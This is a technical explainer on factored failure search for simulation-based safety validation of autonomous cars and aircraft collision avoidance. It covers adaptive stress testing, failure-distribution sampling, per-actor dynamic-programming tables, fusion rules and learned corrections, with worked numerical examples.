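# Searching for failures one actor at a time in simulations with many actors

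## Why split a failure search by actor?

Before an autonomous system goes into use, safety validation checks whether and how it fails. Much of this work happens in simulation, because testing an unfinished car or aircraft controller in the real world can be dangerous. Testers vary what happens around the simulated system and look for runs that end in failure. When the scene includes several other actors, such as cars, aircraft or pedestrians, there are soon more possible variations than any computer can try. Factored search is one way around this. It solves a small failure-search problem for each actor separately, then combines the solutions.

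*Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition* (Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer, 2020) is the main demonstration of the method, and most of the terms come from its larger test scene. In that scene, an autonomous car has to turn left onto a two-lane road with four other cars on it. The turning car is the system under test, or ego, and the other four cars are the actors. The ego's policy (the rule that turns what it observes into acceleration and braking) stays the same throughout. The testers treat the policy as a black box, which means they can run it but do not use its inner workings.

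Every 0.18 seconds of simulated time, each actor in the study gets one of seven options: no disturbance, a medium or major slowdown, a medium or major speedup, a flip of the turn signal, or a flip of the actor's hidden intention to turn. A joint disturbance consists of one option for every actor. The disturbance model, written p(x | s), is the probability of disturbance x in state s during ordinary operation. Each medium change of speed has a probability of 0.01 per step and each of the other four disturbances 0.001, which leaves 0.976 for no disturbance. These numbers are placeholders. Corso and his co-authors write that such a model should come from real driving data, which they did not have.

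A rollout is one simulated run from a starting state to its end. The set of failure states, E, consists of the states in which the ego has hit another car. The failure probability v(s) is the chance that a rollout now in state s ends in E under the disturbance model. In one failure the study reports, the last car on the left switches on its turn signal but drives straight through the intersection. Under its rules, the ego takes the signal as a sign that the car will turn, so it pulls out too early.

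### What random simulation misses

The obvious way to look for failures is Monte Carlo simulation, which draws disturbances from p(x | s) and runs the simulator many times. Its results are unbiased, but it finds failures slowly. In the driving study, it found 0.008 failures per run with one other car and 0.0011 with four. At the second rate, a failure occurs about once in 900 runs, and a batch of 1,000 runs has roughly a one-in-three chance of containing none (both figures are calculated from the published rate).

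A simple rule-based driver at a T-intersection is an easy case. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) describes a search for failures in prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The failure is a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. In one large set of simulated encounters cited in the paper, this happened in about 1.7 of every 10,000 encounters with a version of ACAS X. The paper also compares Monte Carlo simulation with a guided search, giving both the same computing time on 100 two-aircraft encounters. The guided search found more near mid-air collisions as the time allowance grew, while Monte Carlo found none at any allowance tested.

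Failures that need several disturbances are rare because the probabilities multiply. Under the driving study's disturbance model, a failure that needs one particular 1-in-1,000 disturbance at one particular step happens about once in a thousand runs, and a failure that needs two of them happens about once in a million. Mature systems tend to fail only when several things go wrong. Lee and his co-authors, for example, rarely found a near mid-air collision with a single cause.

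A tester can make rare disturbances more common, for example by drawing all seven options with equal probability. This produces more crashes, but most of them are implausible because they combine several unlikely disturbances. The tester needs a proposal distribution (the distribution from which the search draws its disturbances) that makes failures common while keeping them plausible.

### Adaptive stress testing

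Lee and his co-authors model the search as a Markov decision process, in which a decision-maker repeatedly observes a state, takes an action, receives a reward and arrives in a new state. In adaptive stress testing, the decision-maker is an adversary that controls the surroundings, whereas in such models it is usually the robot or the car. The adversary's actions are disturbances, and its reward is highest when the system under test fails.

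The reward has three parts. At each ordinary step, the adversary receives log p(x | s), which is a small penalty for a common disturbance and a large one for a rare disturbance. If the run ends in failure, it receives a fixed bonus. Otherwise, it receives a penalty equal to the miss distance, such as the closest that two aircraft came to each other. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so among runs that fail, the one with the highest total reward is the most probable. The bonus has to be large enough that any failure scores higher than any safe run. The miss distance matters before the search has found a failure, because it distinguishes a near miss from a run in which nothing came close.

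Standard reinforcement-learning algorithms can then run the search. The search for failures in ACAS X used Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree of disturbance sequences and devotes most of its runs to promising branches while still trying those it has explored less. The prototype was compiled software with a hidden internal state, so instead of choosing disturbances directly, the search chose seeds for the simulator's random-number generator, and the same seeds always reproduce the same run.

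The search found near mid-air collisions in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and in 25 of 100 encounters among three. The two sets had different starting conditions and search budgets, so these rates are not directly comparable. Some of the three-aircraft cases had a cause that two aircraft could not have produced. Each pair of ACAS X units exchanges messages to settle which aircraft climbs and which descends. An aircraft that receives contradictory messages from two neighbours normally stays level while the others go around it. In these runs, all three aircraft received contradictory messages, and all three received the same instruction. The developers already knew of the problem and were working on it.

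Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, name two weaknesses of adaptive stress testing. It needs accurate models of every actor in the scene, and its search can settle on a failure that is more likely than similar ones but not the most likely overall.

### One failure, the likeliest failure, or all of them

Adaptive stress testing pursues one of several possible testing aims. The least demanding is falsification, which *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) defines as finding any sequence of disturbances that makes the system violate its specification. One counterexample matters for a component that should never fail, but it may matter very little for a car in traffic, since another driver can always swerve into its lane at the last moment and cause a crash that no policy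 could prevent.

Searching for the most likely failure deals with that objection. Koren and his co-authors also point out that every other failure is at most as likely, so the result puts an upper limit on the probability of each. But that doesn't limit their combined probability. In a hypothetical simulator with exactly three failing runs, of probability 0.0004, 0.0003 and 0.0003, falsification may stop at any of them. A search for the most likely failure returns the first and leaves out the other two, which together account for 60% of the total failure probability.

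The driving study aims at the whole failure distribution, the distribution of runs given that they end in failure. If τ is a run that starts in state s₀ and p(τ) is its ordinary probability, the failure distribution is

f(τ) = p(τ) / v(s₀) if τ ends in failure, and 0 otherwise.

In the invented example, samples from f would contain the three failures in a 40:30:30 ratio. The distribution f also helps with the survey's third task, estimating how often the system fails overall, because using f as the proposal distribution gives that estimate the smallest variance.

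Nobody can sample from f directly, since the formula already contains the unknown failure probability and there are far too many runs to list. The driving study gets there step by step. In state s, the search picks disturbance x with probability

p(x | s) · v(s′) / v(s),

where s′ is the state to which x leads. Corso and colleagues prove that runs built this way follow f exactly, provided that the next state depends only on the current state and the disturbance. Suppose that a major speedup (probability 0.001) leads to a state with a failure probability of 0.5, while no disturbance (probability 0.976) leads to one with 0.0005. The products are 0.0005 and 0.00049, so the search picks the two about equally often, although in ordinary traffic the speedup is nearly a thousand times rarer. A tester who knows v(s) for every state therefore has everything the search needs. With more than one actor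 in the scene, getting v(s) becomes the hard part.

### How the numbers grow

The number of possible states grows exponentially with the number of actors. In the study, each car is reduced to 900 possible states, built from its position, speed, lane and turn signal. The ego and one actor together have 900², or 810,000, combinations, which a computer can work through. Five cars have 900⁵, or about 590 trillion. Both totals are calculated from the published figure of 900. This growth is the basic reason for splitting the scene into pair subproblems, each with only the ego and one actor.

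The number of joint disturbances grows exponentially with the number of actors. With seven options per actor, four actors have 7⁴ = 2,401 joint disturbances at every step, but only 4 × 7 = 28 options if each actor's are listed separately. With eight actors, there are about 5.8 million joint disturbances and 56 separate options.

It is tempting to credit the drop from 2,401 to 28 to the pair subproblems, but they do not bring it about on their own. Once the pair solutions are in hand, the search still has to run in the full scene, where all four actors are present and a joint disturbance is due at every step. To get down to 28, the authors added a rule that only one actor may act per time step. They say openly that the rule "reduces the complexity of possible failure modes", and they accept this as the price of a tractable problem. (The 28 counts "no disturbance" four times, once per actor.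 If the other three actors simply drive normally, there are 25 distinct joint disturbances.)

Even with 28 options per step, there are far too many sequences to try them all over a whole run. The collision illustrated in the study had happened by 3.42 seconds, or 19 steps. Over 19 steps, there are about 10⁶⁴ sequences of joint disturbances in the unrestricted scene and about 10²⁷ under the one-actor rule (these counts are also derived). The rule makes it practical to consider every option at a single step, but the search still needs a good estimate of v(s) to guide it from one step to the next.

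### Where the idea came from

Factored search grew out of work on how a single agent can pursue several goals. *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Russell and Zimdars, 2003) describes an agent built from subagents, each with its own reward. For each available action, every subagent estimates a Q-value, the total future reward it expects if the agent takes that action now. A central arbitrator then picks the action with the highest sum of Q-values. The resulting behaviour is globally optimal if the subagents learn with Sarsa, an algorithm that updates each estimate using the action the whole agent actually takes next. With ordinary Q-learning, the behaviour is suboptimal because each subagent updates its estimates as though it would choose the next action itself.

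The idea of splitting a problem into one piece per actor came from work on aircraft collision avoidance. By 2011 researchers could use dynamic programming to compute an optimal strategy for avoiding one intruding aircraft. This method works out the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow it, but the computation did not scale to several intruders. *Decomposition methods for optimized collision avoidance with multiple threats* (2011), a conference paper listed by MIT Lincoln Laboratory, evaluated ways of reusing the one-intruder solution. Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer published an article under the same title in 2012. According to the conference paper's summary, the basic difficulty is that a manoeuvre that avoids one aircraft may create a conflict with another.

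*Decomposition Methods with Deep Corrections for Reinforcement Learning* (Bouton, Julian and colleagues, 2018) used the combined pairwise solution as a first approximation and trained a neural network to correct it in the full problem. In tests on a car avoiding several pedestrians and a fishery with several boats, the corrected solution did better than both the plain combination and a policy trained on the full problem from scratch.

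The 2020 driving study cites that work as its model for the split. The method's other half, estimating failure probability by dynamic programming, also has a precedent in aviation, the work of Chryssanthacopoulos, Kochenderfer and Williams on the probability of conflicts between aircraft. The survey then generalizes the method to any simulator whose components can run individually. In this version, an operator divides the state into components, a fusion function combines their solutions, and a learned term corrects the result. Although the method has a long lineage, there is little direct evidence that it finds failures. The survey's only evidence for the general version is the driving study itself, and three of the survey's five authors wrote that study.

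Earlier work on avoidance helped one agent cope with many others, whereas failure search holds that agent fixed and uses the others to expose its failures. The survey and the driving study cover this reversal only briefly, but the set-up has two consequences.

An aircraft avoiding five intruders chooses from the same few manoeuvres as an aircraft avoiding one, although the state is larger. In failure search, each choice is a joint disturbance, and each new car multiplies the number of possible disturbances by seven. This is why the driving study needed its one-actor rule and the collision-avoidance work did not need a similar one.

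A bad combination of pair solutions is also harder to notice in a failure search than in an avoidance system. An avoidance system that combines them badly produces bad manoeuvres, which simulated encounters will show. A failure search may just find fewer failures, and to the tester that looks the same as a safer car.

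## How is each actor's subproblem set up and solved?

Factored search first splits the scene into pairs and computes a failure probability for every state of each pair. It stores the probabilities in one table per pair, which the search in the full scene can then use.

### Cutting the scene into pairs

A decomposition operator, D, makes the cut. In their survey, Corso and colleagues define it as a function that takes the full state s and returns a set of smaller states:

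D(s) = {s⁽¹⁾, s⁽²⁾, …, s⁽ᵐ⁾}

In the larger scene of the driving study, m is 4. The part s⁽ⁱ⁾ lists the position, speed, lane and turn signal of the ego and of actor i, and omits the other three cars. The four parts overlap because each includes the ego, although the survey describes the parts as independent components.

Each subproblem has its own disturbance set, X⁽ⁱ⁾, which must be smaller than the full set X. Only actor i can deviate from normal driving in pair i, so X⁽ⁱ⁾ contains seven options, while X contains 2,401 joint disturbances.

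D is easy to write because it only drops entries from a list. But the simulator must then run the ego and actor i without the other cars, which can change how they drive. Every car in the study, including the ego, follows a version of the intelligent driver model, a formula that makes a car approach a desired speed (29 m/s here) while keeping its distance from the car ahead. A car that was following another in the full scene has no car ahead of it in its pair.

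### Working backward from collisions

For each pair, the tester wants to find v_i(s⁽ⁱ⁾), the chance that a run now in state s⁽ⁱ⁾ ends in a collision between the ego and actor i. The method is the same for every pair, so the formulas below leave out the index i.

The Bellman equation links the failure probability of a state to those of the states that can follow it:

- v(s) = 1 if s is a failure state.
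- v(s) = 0 if the run has ended in s without a failure.
- v(s) = Σₓ p(x | s) · v(s′) in every other state.

In the third line, s′ is the state that disturbance x leads to. The tester multiplies each disturbance's probability by the failure probability of the state it leads to, then adds up the products.

Dynamic programming solves this equation backward. It assigns every failure state the value 1, then computes the values of the states one step before a failure, then those of the states before them. Corso and colleagues consider this the method's main strength in a failure search, because it can start at a collision and trace what led to it. A rollout runs forward and has to reach a collision by chance first.

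If the state includes the time remaining, one backward pass is enough to compute the values. The driving study's state doesn't include the time remaining, and two cars waiting at a junction can stay in the same state for many steps, so the computer has to sweep through all the states repeatedly until the values settle.

The equation also requires the Markov assumption, which is that the next disturbance and the next state depend only on the current state. According to a blog post from the Stanford AI Lab, this lets the adversary choose each disturbance based on the current state alone, without searching over whole sequences of disturbances.

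The assumption fails if something outside the recorded state affects what happens next, for example if the ego drives more cautiously for a while after a near miss. Adding the missing memory to the state fixes this but makes the table larger. The driving study may have this problem. One of its disturbances flips an actor's hidden intention to turn, but intention is not among the four variables that describe a car. Unless the lane number also encodes it, the table has a single value for two situations that develop differently.

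The study's second assumption is that the dynamics are deterministic, meaning a given state and disturbance always lead to the same next state. All the randomness in a run therefore comes from the disturbances.

### A small example

In an invented example small enough to solve by hand, another car is two units of distance from the ego, and three time steps remain. At each step, the car closes the gap by one unit with probability 0.1 or holds its distance with probability 0.9. A gap of zero is a collision. The state is the gap and the number of steps left, and the table gives v for each state.

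| Steps left | Gap 0 | Gap 1 | Gap 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.271 | 0.028 |

The top row and the "Gap 0" column are known from the start. Every other entry comes from the row above it. With a gap of 1 and two steps left, for instance, v = 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. The starting state has a gap of 2 and three steps left, so

v = 0.1 × 0.19 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.028.

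Monte Carlo simulation would therefore find a collision about once in 36 runs.

### From the table to failing runs

Suppose that a tester learns only that a run from state s ended in failure. How likely is it that the run began with disturbance x? By Bayes' rule, the answer is the ordinary probability of x, times the chance of failure after x, divided by the overall chance of failure from s:

q(x | s) = p(x | s) · v(s′) / v(s)

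The driving study samples x with probability q(x | s) = p(x | s) · v(s′) / v(s). These probabilities add up to 1 because, by the Bellman equation, the products p(x | s) · v(s′) add up to v(s).

To see that the rule samples exactly from the failure distribution, take a run that passes through the states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ under the disturbances x₁, …, xₙ. The probability that the rule produces this run is the product of its steps:

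[p(x₁ | s₀) · v(s₁) / v(s₀)] × [p(x₂ | s₁) · v(s₂) / v(s₁)] × … × [p(xₙ | sₙ₋₁) · v(sₙ) / v(sₙ₋₁)]

The first factor has v(s₁) on top and the second has it underneath, so the two cancel. The same happens to every other value of v except the first and the last. With deterministic dynamics, the remaining probabilities p(x | s) multiply to p(τ), the ordinary probability of the run, which leaves

p(τ) · v(sₙ) / v(s₀).

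If the run ends in failure, v(sₙ) is 1 and the result is p(τ) / v(s₀), which is the definition of the failure distribution. The rule never produces a run that ends safely, because v(sₙ) is then 0.

In the example, the first move closes the gap with probability 0.1 × 0.19 / 0.028 = 0.68, where in ordinary operation the figure is 0.1. After a closing move, the gap is 1 and two steps remain. The second move then closes the gap with probability 0.1 × 1 / 0.19 = 0.53, and the run ends in a collision. If the car holds instead, one step remains, and the rule closes the gap with probability 0.1 × 1 / 0.1 = 1. If the car holds on the first step, both remaining moves have to close the gap, and the rule gives each of them probability 1. Every sampled run fails, in one of three ways:

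| Run | Ordinary probability | Probability under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Close, close | 0.010 | 0.36 |
| Close, hold, close | 0.009 | 0.32 |
| Hold, close, close | 0.009 | 0.32 |

The rule doesn't always push as hard as it can towards a collision. A search that closed the gap at every opportunity would produce only the first of these runs and miss the other two, which account for 64% of the failure probability.

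### When the table is wrong

In a realistic scene, the table only approximates v, so the products p(x | s) · v(s′) don't add up exactly to the table's entry for s. The search therefore divides each product by their sum. Because of the approximation, the sampled runs don't follow the failure distribution exactly either.

An entry that is wrong but above zero makes some failures turn up too often and others too rarely. To correct for this when estimating the overall failure probability, the tester can weight each failing run by its ordinary probability divided by its probability under the search.

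The weights cannot correct an entry of zero where the true value is positive. For the estimate to be unbiased, the proposal must give a positive probability to every failing run that can occur in ordinary operation (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024, *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*).

In the gap example, suppose that the entry for a gap of 2 with two steps left is 0 instead of 0.01. The search then always closes the gap on the first move, so it never produces the run "hold, close, close". Every run still ends in a collision, and each has a weight of 0.019. Because the weights are identical, a tester would conclude that the failure probability is 0.019, when it is actually 0.028.

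Randomness that the tester has not included among the disturbances, such as noise in the ego's sensors, causes a different problem. The tester still chooses x, but the next state now also depends on chance, so some sampled runs end safely even if v is exact. The randomness also changes the best proposal for estimating the failure probability. Corso and colleagues quote a result by Uesato and colleagues (2019), who weight each disturbance sequence by the square root of its chance of failure. If one sequence fails 64% of the time and an equally common one fails 1% of the time, the search should try the first sequence eight times as often as the second. Weighting by the chance of failure itself would make the ratio 64 to 1.

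### What a table costs

Corso and colleagues represent each car with 900 states, which combine 15 positions, 15 speeds, two lanes and two turn-signal settings. A pair of cars therefore has 810,000 states. Trying all seven disturbances in each state requires 5.67 million one-step simulations per sweep. A sweep would take about six seconds, assuming a million steps per second.

At eight bytes per entry, a table for all five cars would need 4.7 million gigabytes. A single sweep at the same speed would take about 500 years, even under the one-actor rule. All these totals are calculated from the published grid. Splitting the scene replaces this table with four pair tables. Each additional car adds one pair table, but would make the full table 900 times larger.

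If two actors drive by the same rules and can reach the same positions, one pair table can serve both. The work on aircraft avoidance similarly reused its solution for one intruder. The driving study, however, computed a solution for each of its four pairs.

Dynamic programming has the same limit in other fields. *Risk-averse autonomous systems* (2021), a review of control methods, reports that large state spaces and long time horizons require too much memory, time and energy. Corso's thesis, *Algorithms for black-box safety validation* (2021), also lists the size of the state space as a possible limit on sampling by state.

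Even for a pair, the grid has only 15 values for speed. The study uses local approximation, which estimates the value of a state between grid points from the points around it. Rounding each speed to the nearest grid value could erase the effect of a single disturbance. If the 15 values were evenly spaced from 0 to 29 m/s (an assumption, since the study gives no range), they would be about 2.1 m/s apart. A major speedup adds 3 m/s² for 0.18 seconds, which changes the speed by only 0.54 m/s, so a car that started on a grid value would be rounded back to it.

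Local approximation loses accuracy close to a collision, where a metre or two can separate a crash from a miss. At 29 m/s, a car covers 5.2 metres in one time step. If the grid points are several metres apart, the approximation turns a sharp boundary between safe and unsafe states into a gradual slope. A failure that depends on a narrow range of positions may fall between the points and not appear in the table. A finer grid helps, but doubling the number of positions and speeds makes a pair table 16 times larger.

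These errors can waste runs. In the study's two-car test, which needed no splitting, about 17% of the guided runs ended in failure. With an exact v, every run would have ended in failure, except any that started from a state where no failure was possible. The errors do not cause false alarms, because the rollouts run in the simulator itself, so any collision found has happened there.

Delecki and colleagues replace the grid and the table with a neural network that takes the current state and returns a bell-shaped distribution over the next disturbance. Training alternates between sampling runs from the current network and adjusting it to make the runs closest to the failure distribution more likely. At first almost every run is safe and so has zero probability under the failure distribution, which would leave the network with nothing to learn from. They therefore smooth that distribution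 so that near misses also get some probability. On four test systems, they report more accurate failure estimates than the methods they compared against. Their network handles the whole disturbance at once instead of splitting it by actor, so decomposition is not the only way to deal with a large state space.

Delecki and his co-authors define the failure distribution as the driving study does. Two of them, Katz and Kochenderfer, also wrote the textbook *Algorithms for Validation* with Corso and Moss. The publisher's summary lists falsification and failure probability estimation among the book's topics. It doesn't mention decomposition, but it is too brief to rule out that the book covers it. A talk at JuliaCon (2025), a conference on the Julia programming language, applies some of the book's algorithms to a scene that is already a single pair, two aircraft on a collision course.

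### What the simulator must allow

To fill in a table, the tester must be able to remove all the actors but one and put that actor and the vehicle under test in any state on the grid, including states that ordinary driving would never reach. The simulator must then apply a chosen disturbance, advance by one step and return the new state.

Corso and colleagues point out that only some validation algorithms need this kind of access, and that it can be hard to get. A high-fidelity simulator may be so large and complex that its internal state is difficult to read at every step. The testers who searched for failures in ACAS X did without this access by choosing random seeds, but they could not have filled in a table of v that way. Factored search can treat the ego's policy as a black box, but it needs much more control over the rest of the simulation.

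That control has to include any information the ego keeps from earlier steps. A car that tracks its neighbours over several camera frames may behave differently depending on what those frames contained. If the tester can place the car but cannot set its tracker, every one-step simulation starts with an empty or incorrect history. Running the simulation for a few steps first would fill the tracker, but by then the cars would have moved from the state the tester wanted to measure.

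## How are the separate answers combined and corrected?

Once the pair tables are full, each state of the scene has one failure probability per actor. A fusion rule combines these probabilities into the single number the search needs. Corso and colleagues' survey suggests simple arithmetic such as the mean, the maximum or the minimum. Planning researchers also use the sum, and a fifth rule, from elementary probability, applies when failures are independent of each other.

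### Five fusion rules on one case

Suppose a scene has two actors, with v₁ = 0.3 and v₂ = 0.1, and that both values still hold when both actors are present. Actor 1's behaviour is then enough to cause a collision in 30% of runs, and actor 2's in 10%. The scene fails whenever at least one actor's behaviour is enough, so its failure rate depends on how much the two sets of runs overlap. The rate is 40% if they don't overlap, and 30% if the 10% lies entirely inside the 30%.

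| Fusion rule | Estimate | When it is exact |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.4 | The two failures never fall in the same run |
| 1 − (0.7 × 0.9) | 0.37 | The two failures are independent |
| Maximum | 0.3 | Actor 2 is only ever enough when actor 1 is too |
| Mean | 0.2 | Never, in this case |
| Minimum | 0.1 | Never, in this case |

The mean and the minimum fall outside the possible range of 0.3 to 0.4. The minimum, 0.1, is instead the largest possible share of runs in which both actors would cause a collision.

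Conversely, the sum can be too high but never too low. With four actors at 0.3 each, it gives 1.2, which is not a probability. For rare failures the error is tiny, because runs with two failures are even rarer. For example, pair values of 0.003 and 0.001 add up to 0.004, while the formula for independent failures gives 0.003997.

*Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) compares the sum of all the pairs' collision probabilities with the result of Monte Carlo simulation. For seven agents moving among the cells of a grid, the sum was 0.41% and the simulation gave 0.38%. The error grows with the number of pairs. Ten agents form 45 pairs, and at about 0.03% each the sum is 1.35%, above the paper's safety threshold of 1% even though every pair is safe by itself. The sum is a true upper bound only if the pair probabilities are correct,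 which required modelling the agents outside each pair as well, because every agent reacts to its neighbours.

For finding failures, the size of the estimate matters less than how it changes from one possible next state to another. The search divides each product p(x | s) · v(s′) by the sum of all these products, so any constant factor cancels. The mean of m pair values is their sum divided by m, so using the mean or the sum produces exactly the same search if the tester applies the same formula everywhere, including at collision states. The choice between them matters only when the tester wants the failure probability itself.

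Using the maximum does change the search. Suppose that a disturbance raises v₂ from 0.1 to 0.25 and leaves v₁ at 0.3. The sum rises by 38% and the independent estimate by 28%, so a search using either one would favour the disturbance. The maximum stays at 0.3, so a search using it would not. Disturbances to the less dangerous actor raise the maximum only once they make that actor the most dangerous one, which may take several steps.

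Taking the minimum fails in ordinary traffic. A car that has already driven through the junction can no longer hit the ego, so its pair value is 0, which makes the minimum for the whole scene 0. Every product in the search is then 0, and the search has no basis for choosing.

### Why planners take the minimum

The minimum is probably on the list because it is a sensible rule in planning, which uses utilities, so a low value means danger. *Pedestrian Collision Avoidance System for Scenarios with Occlusions* (2019) solves the problem of avoiding one pedestrian, then scores each action by its lowest utility over all the pedestrians.

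The car acts on the answer for the most critical pedestrian. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Scene Decomposition for Navigating Complex Urban Environments* (2019) does the same for cars and pedestrians together, using the lowest utility and the lowest probability of success, so distant road users don't affect the decision. The computation needed to combine the answers grows only linearly with the number of road users.

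To carry the rule over to failure search, the tester has to flip it. If utility is the chance of avoiding a collision, the two actors above have utilities of 0.7 and 0.9. The lower one, 0.7, belongs to actor 1, which has the higher failure probability. In general,

minᵢ (1 − vᵢ) = 1 − maxᵢ vᵢ,

so the minimum utility corresponds to the maximum failure probability. A tester who takes the minimum of the failure probabilities instead is following the least dangerous actor in the scene. The match is exact only when utility measures nothing except collisions. Planners usually reward progress too.

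That reward for progress also explains why sums can mislead a planner. Bouton and colleagues note that a sum gives a pedestrian in a safe place the same weight as one in danger. Suppose that accelerating gains 0.02 in utility with respect to each of nine distant pedestrians, because the car arrives sooner, and loses 0.15 with respect to one who is close. The total is +0.03, so a planner using the sum would accelerate, while one using the minimum would probably brake. Failure probabilities cannot cancel in this way, because a harmless actor adds 0 to the sum and so cannot offset a dangerous one.

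### Selfish estimates

A fusion rule can also go wrong because of how the separate values were produced. In Russell and Zimdars's Q-decomposition, ordinary Q-learning produces what Bouton and colleagues call "selfish" values, which are computed as if each subagent would make every later choice itself.

In *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017) describe the error as swapping the order of a maximum and a sum. The agent can take only one action, so its true value is the largest sum of the subagents' values for any single action. Selfish estimates instead add up each subagent's own maximum. This total is at least as large as the true value, and larger whenever the subagents prefer different actions.

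Their simplest example has an agent with three choices: collect reward 1, collect reward 2, or stay put. Collecting either reward ends the run. Suppose both rewards are worth 1 and each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9. Collecting one scores 1. Staying put scores 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8, because each subagent expects to collect its own reward on the next step. The agent therefore stays put, faces the same choice on the next step, and never collects either reward.

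The same thing can happen in a failure search that maximises over disturbances, as adaptive stress testing does. An invented example uses the driving study's probabilities and its rule that only one actor may act per step. Two cars can each hit the ego by making a major speedup, which has probability 0.001, at this step or the next. Each pair table stores the probability of its most likely failing run, which is 0.001.

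- Disturbing one car now causes a collision and scores 0.001 × 1 = 0.001.
- Waiting has probability 0.976 and leads to a state where the two tables still hold 0.001 each. It scores 0.976 × 0.002, or about 0.00195.

Waiting is worth 0.976 × 0.001, slightly less than acting at once, because only one of the two collisions can follow. It looks almost twice as good as acting at once when both collisions are counted. With a longer window, the search would keep waiting until the last step when a speedup would still work.

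A search that evaluates v under the disturbance model avoids this error. The Bellman equation for v averages over disturbances rather than taking a maximum, and the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages. In the same example, each car has about a 0.002 chance of a major speedup in the two steps. These chances sum to about 0.004, which is also approximately the chance that at least one car has a major speedup.

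Laroche and colleagues prove the corresponding result for agnostic planning, in which each subagent assumes that future actions will be random. The local values then add up to the value of random behaviour for the whole agent. This is a serious drawback for a planner, because an agent that expects to move at random overestimates the danger near a hazard. In their test game, a maze with fruit to collect and two ghosts to avoid, the agnostic agent failed to gather the fruit near the ghosts efficiently. A failure search avoids this problem because v describes random disturbances, drawn from p(x | s).

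The one-actor rule still causes some mismatch. A pair table allows its actor to be disturbed at any step, but in the restricted scene a disturbance to one car rules out a disturbance to the others. This matters little at ordinary rates, because each car is disturbed in 2.4% of steps and, if disturbances are independent, two given cars are disturbed together in only about 0.06%. But selfish tables that maximise over disturbances have each actor disturbed at every useful step.

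Even after averaging over disturbances, the sum is the expected number of actors whose behaviour would cause a collision. This is higher than the probability of failure, which is the chance that at least one actor causes a collision, whenever two actors can do so in the same run. The values being summed also have to hold in the full scene, where the ego vehicle reacts to every car at once.

Failure probabilities also have the advantage of sharing a scale, unlike general utilities. A failure probability of 0.1 means the same for a truck as for a pedestrian. In *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning*, Simpkins and Isbell (2019) tested a simulated rabbit on a grid, with one module for finding food and another for avoiding a wolf. When they multiplied the wolf module's rewards by ten, the agent that added the modules' values converged to a lower score. Rewards based on miss distance also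 lack a shared scale across actors, so a tester who splits adaptive stress testing by actor may have to rescale the parts before adding them.

### Adding a correction

No fixed rule can tell from the pair values alone how the actors affect one another, for example whether the ego will brake for one car and stop in the path of another. A learned correction gets this information from rollouts of the full scene. The survey gives an additive version,

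v(s) ≈ fused value + δ(s),

where δ is a trained function of the full state. If the true value in the two-actor case is 0.37, δ has to supply −0.03 on top of the sum or +0.07 on top of the maximum.

The survey credits this approach to the driving study, but that study used a weighted average instead. The additive form matches the work of Bouton and colleagues, who took it from multi-fidelity optimization. Engineers there run a fast, rough model many times and a slow, accurate model a few times, then learn the difference between them. Here the fast model is the fused pair solution, which stays frozen while δ is trained. Training only has to bring δ to zero if the fused solution is already exact, but it is as hard as solving the full problem from scratch if the fused solution is worthless.

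The formula can produce a total below 0 or above 1. For example, adding a correction of −0.05 to a fused value of 0.02 gives an estimate of −0.03, and the search cannot choose a disturbance with a negative probability. Raising negative totals to a small positive value is safer than raising them to zero, because the search would never enter states with an estimate of zero, even if the only problem there was a small error in δ.

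Another possible fix, which neither paper proposes, is to add the correction on the scale of log-odds, log(v / (1 − v)), and convert the total back to a probability. A value of 0.3 has log-odds of −0.85, and adding 0.32 gives −0.53, which converts back to 0.37. The result stays between 0 and 1 for any finite correction. But a fused value of exactly 0 has log-odds of minus infinity, so no finite correction can raise it, whereas adding the correction directly to the value can.

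### What the additive correction achieved in planning

Bouton and colleagues tested the additive correction on two planning problems, neither of which was a search for failures. In the first, a commissioner sets the catch for ten fishing boats, each in its own region, for 100 seasons or until the stock collapses. Each season, a boat may take 10%, 30%, 50% or all of the fish in its region, which makes 4¹⁰, or about a million, joint decisions. The remaining fish breed and spread evenly over the regions, so a boat that takes all its fish harms the other nine, and a value learned for a single boat cannot include that harm.

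The researchers trained a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates Q-values, for one boat and summed its values over all ten boats. They compared this sum with the corrected sum and with a decomposed deep Q-network, which has one network per boat but gives each the state of the whole fishery and trains it on the total reward. The corrected method and the decomposed network each used 160,000 samples, which the corrected method split into 100,000 for the single-boat solution and 60,000 for the correction.

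| Policy for ten boats | Average score over 100 simulations |
|---|---|
| Always take 10% | 8.47 |
| Always take 30% | 12.47 |
| Summed single-boat values | 12.62 |
| Decomposed deep Q-network | 13.7 |
| Summed values with correction | 13.9 |

The plain sum barely beat a fixed quota of 30%. The correction raised its score by about 10%. Some of that gain may come from better information, because the correction networks receive the fish counts of all ten regions, while the single-boat network receives the count of only one. The corrected sum's lead over the decomposed network is small.

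In the second problem, a car has to get through a crosswalk without hitting any of up to ten pedestrians, some of whom are hidden by an obstacle. It can brake hard, brake moderately, hold its speed or accelerate, and it receives +1 for crossing, −1 for a collision and 0 if it takes longer than 20 seconds. Every method had a million training samples, which the corrected methods split equally between the single-pedestrian solution and the correction. The researchers trained many versions of each method and compared the fastest ones that had no collisions in 1,000 simulations.

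| Method | Without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of utilities | 10.06 s | 9.84 s |
| Minimum utility | 9.65 s | 8.38 s |
| Network trained on the full problem | 10.70 s | – |

The correction reduced crossing time by 2% with the sum and 13% with the minimum. The minimum was already better before the correction, so the choice of fusion rule still mattered after training. Even without a correction, both fused policies were faster than the network trained on the full problem.

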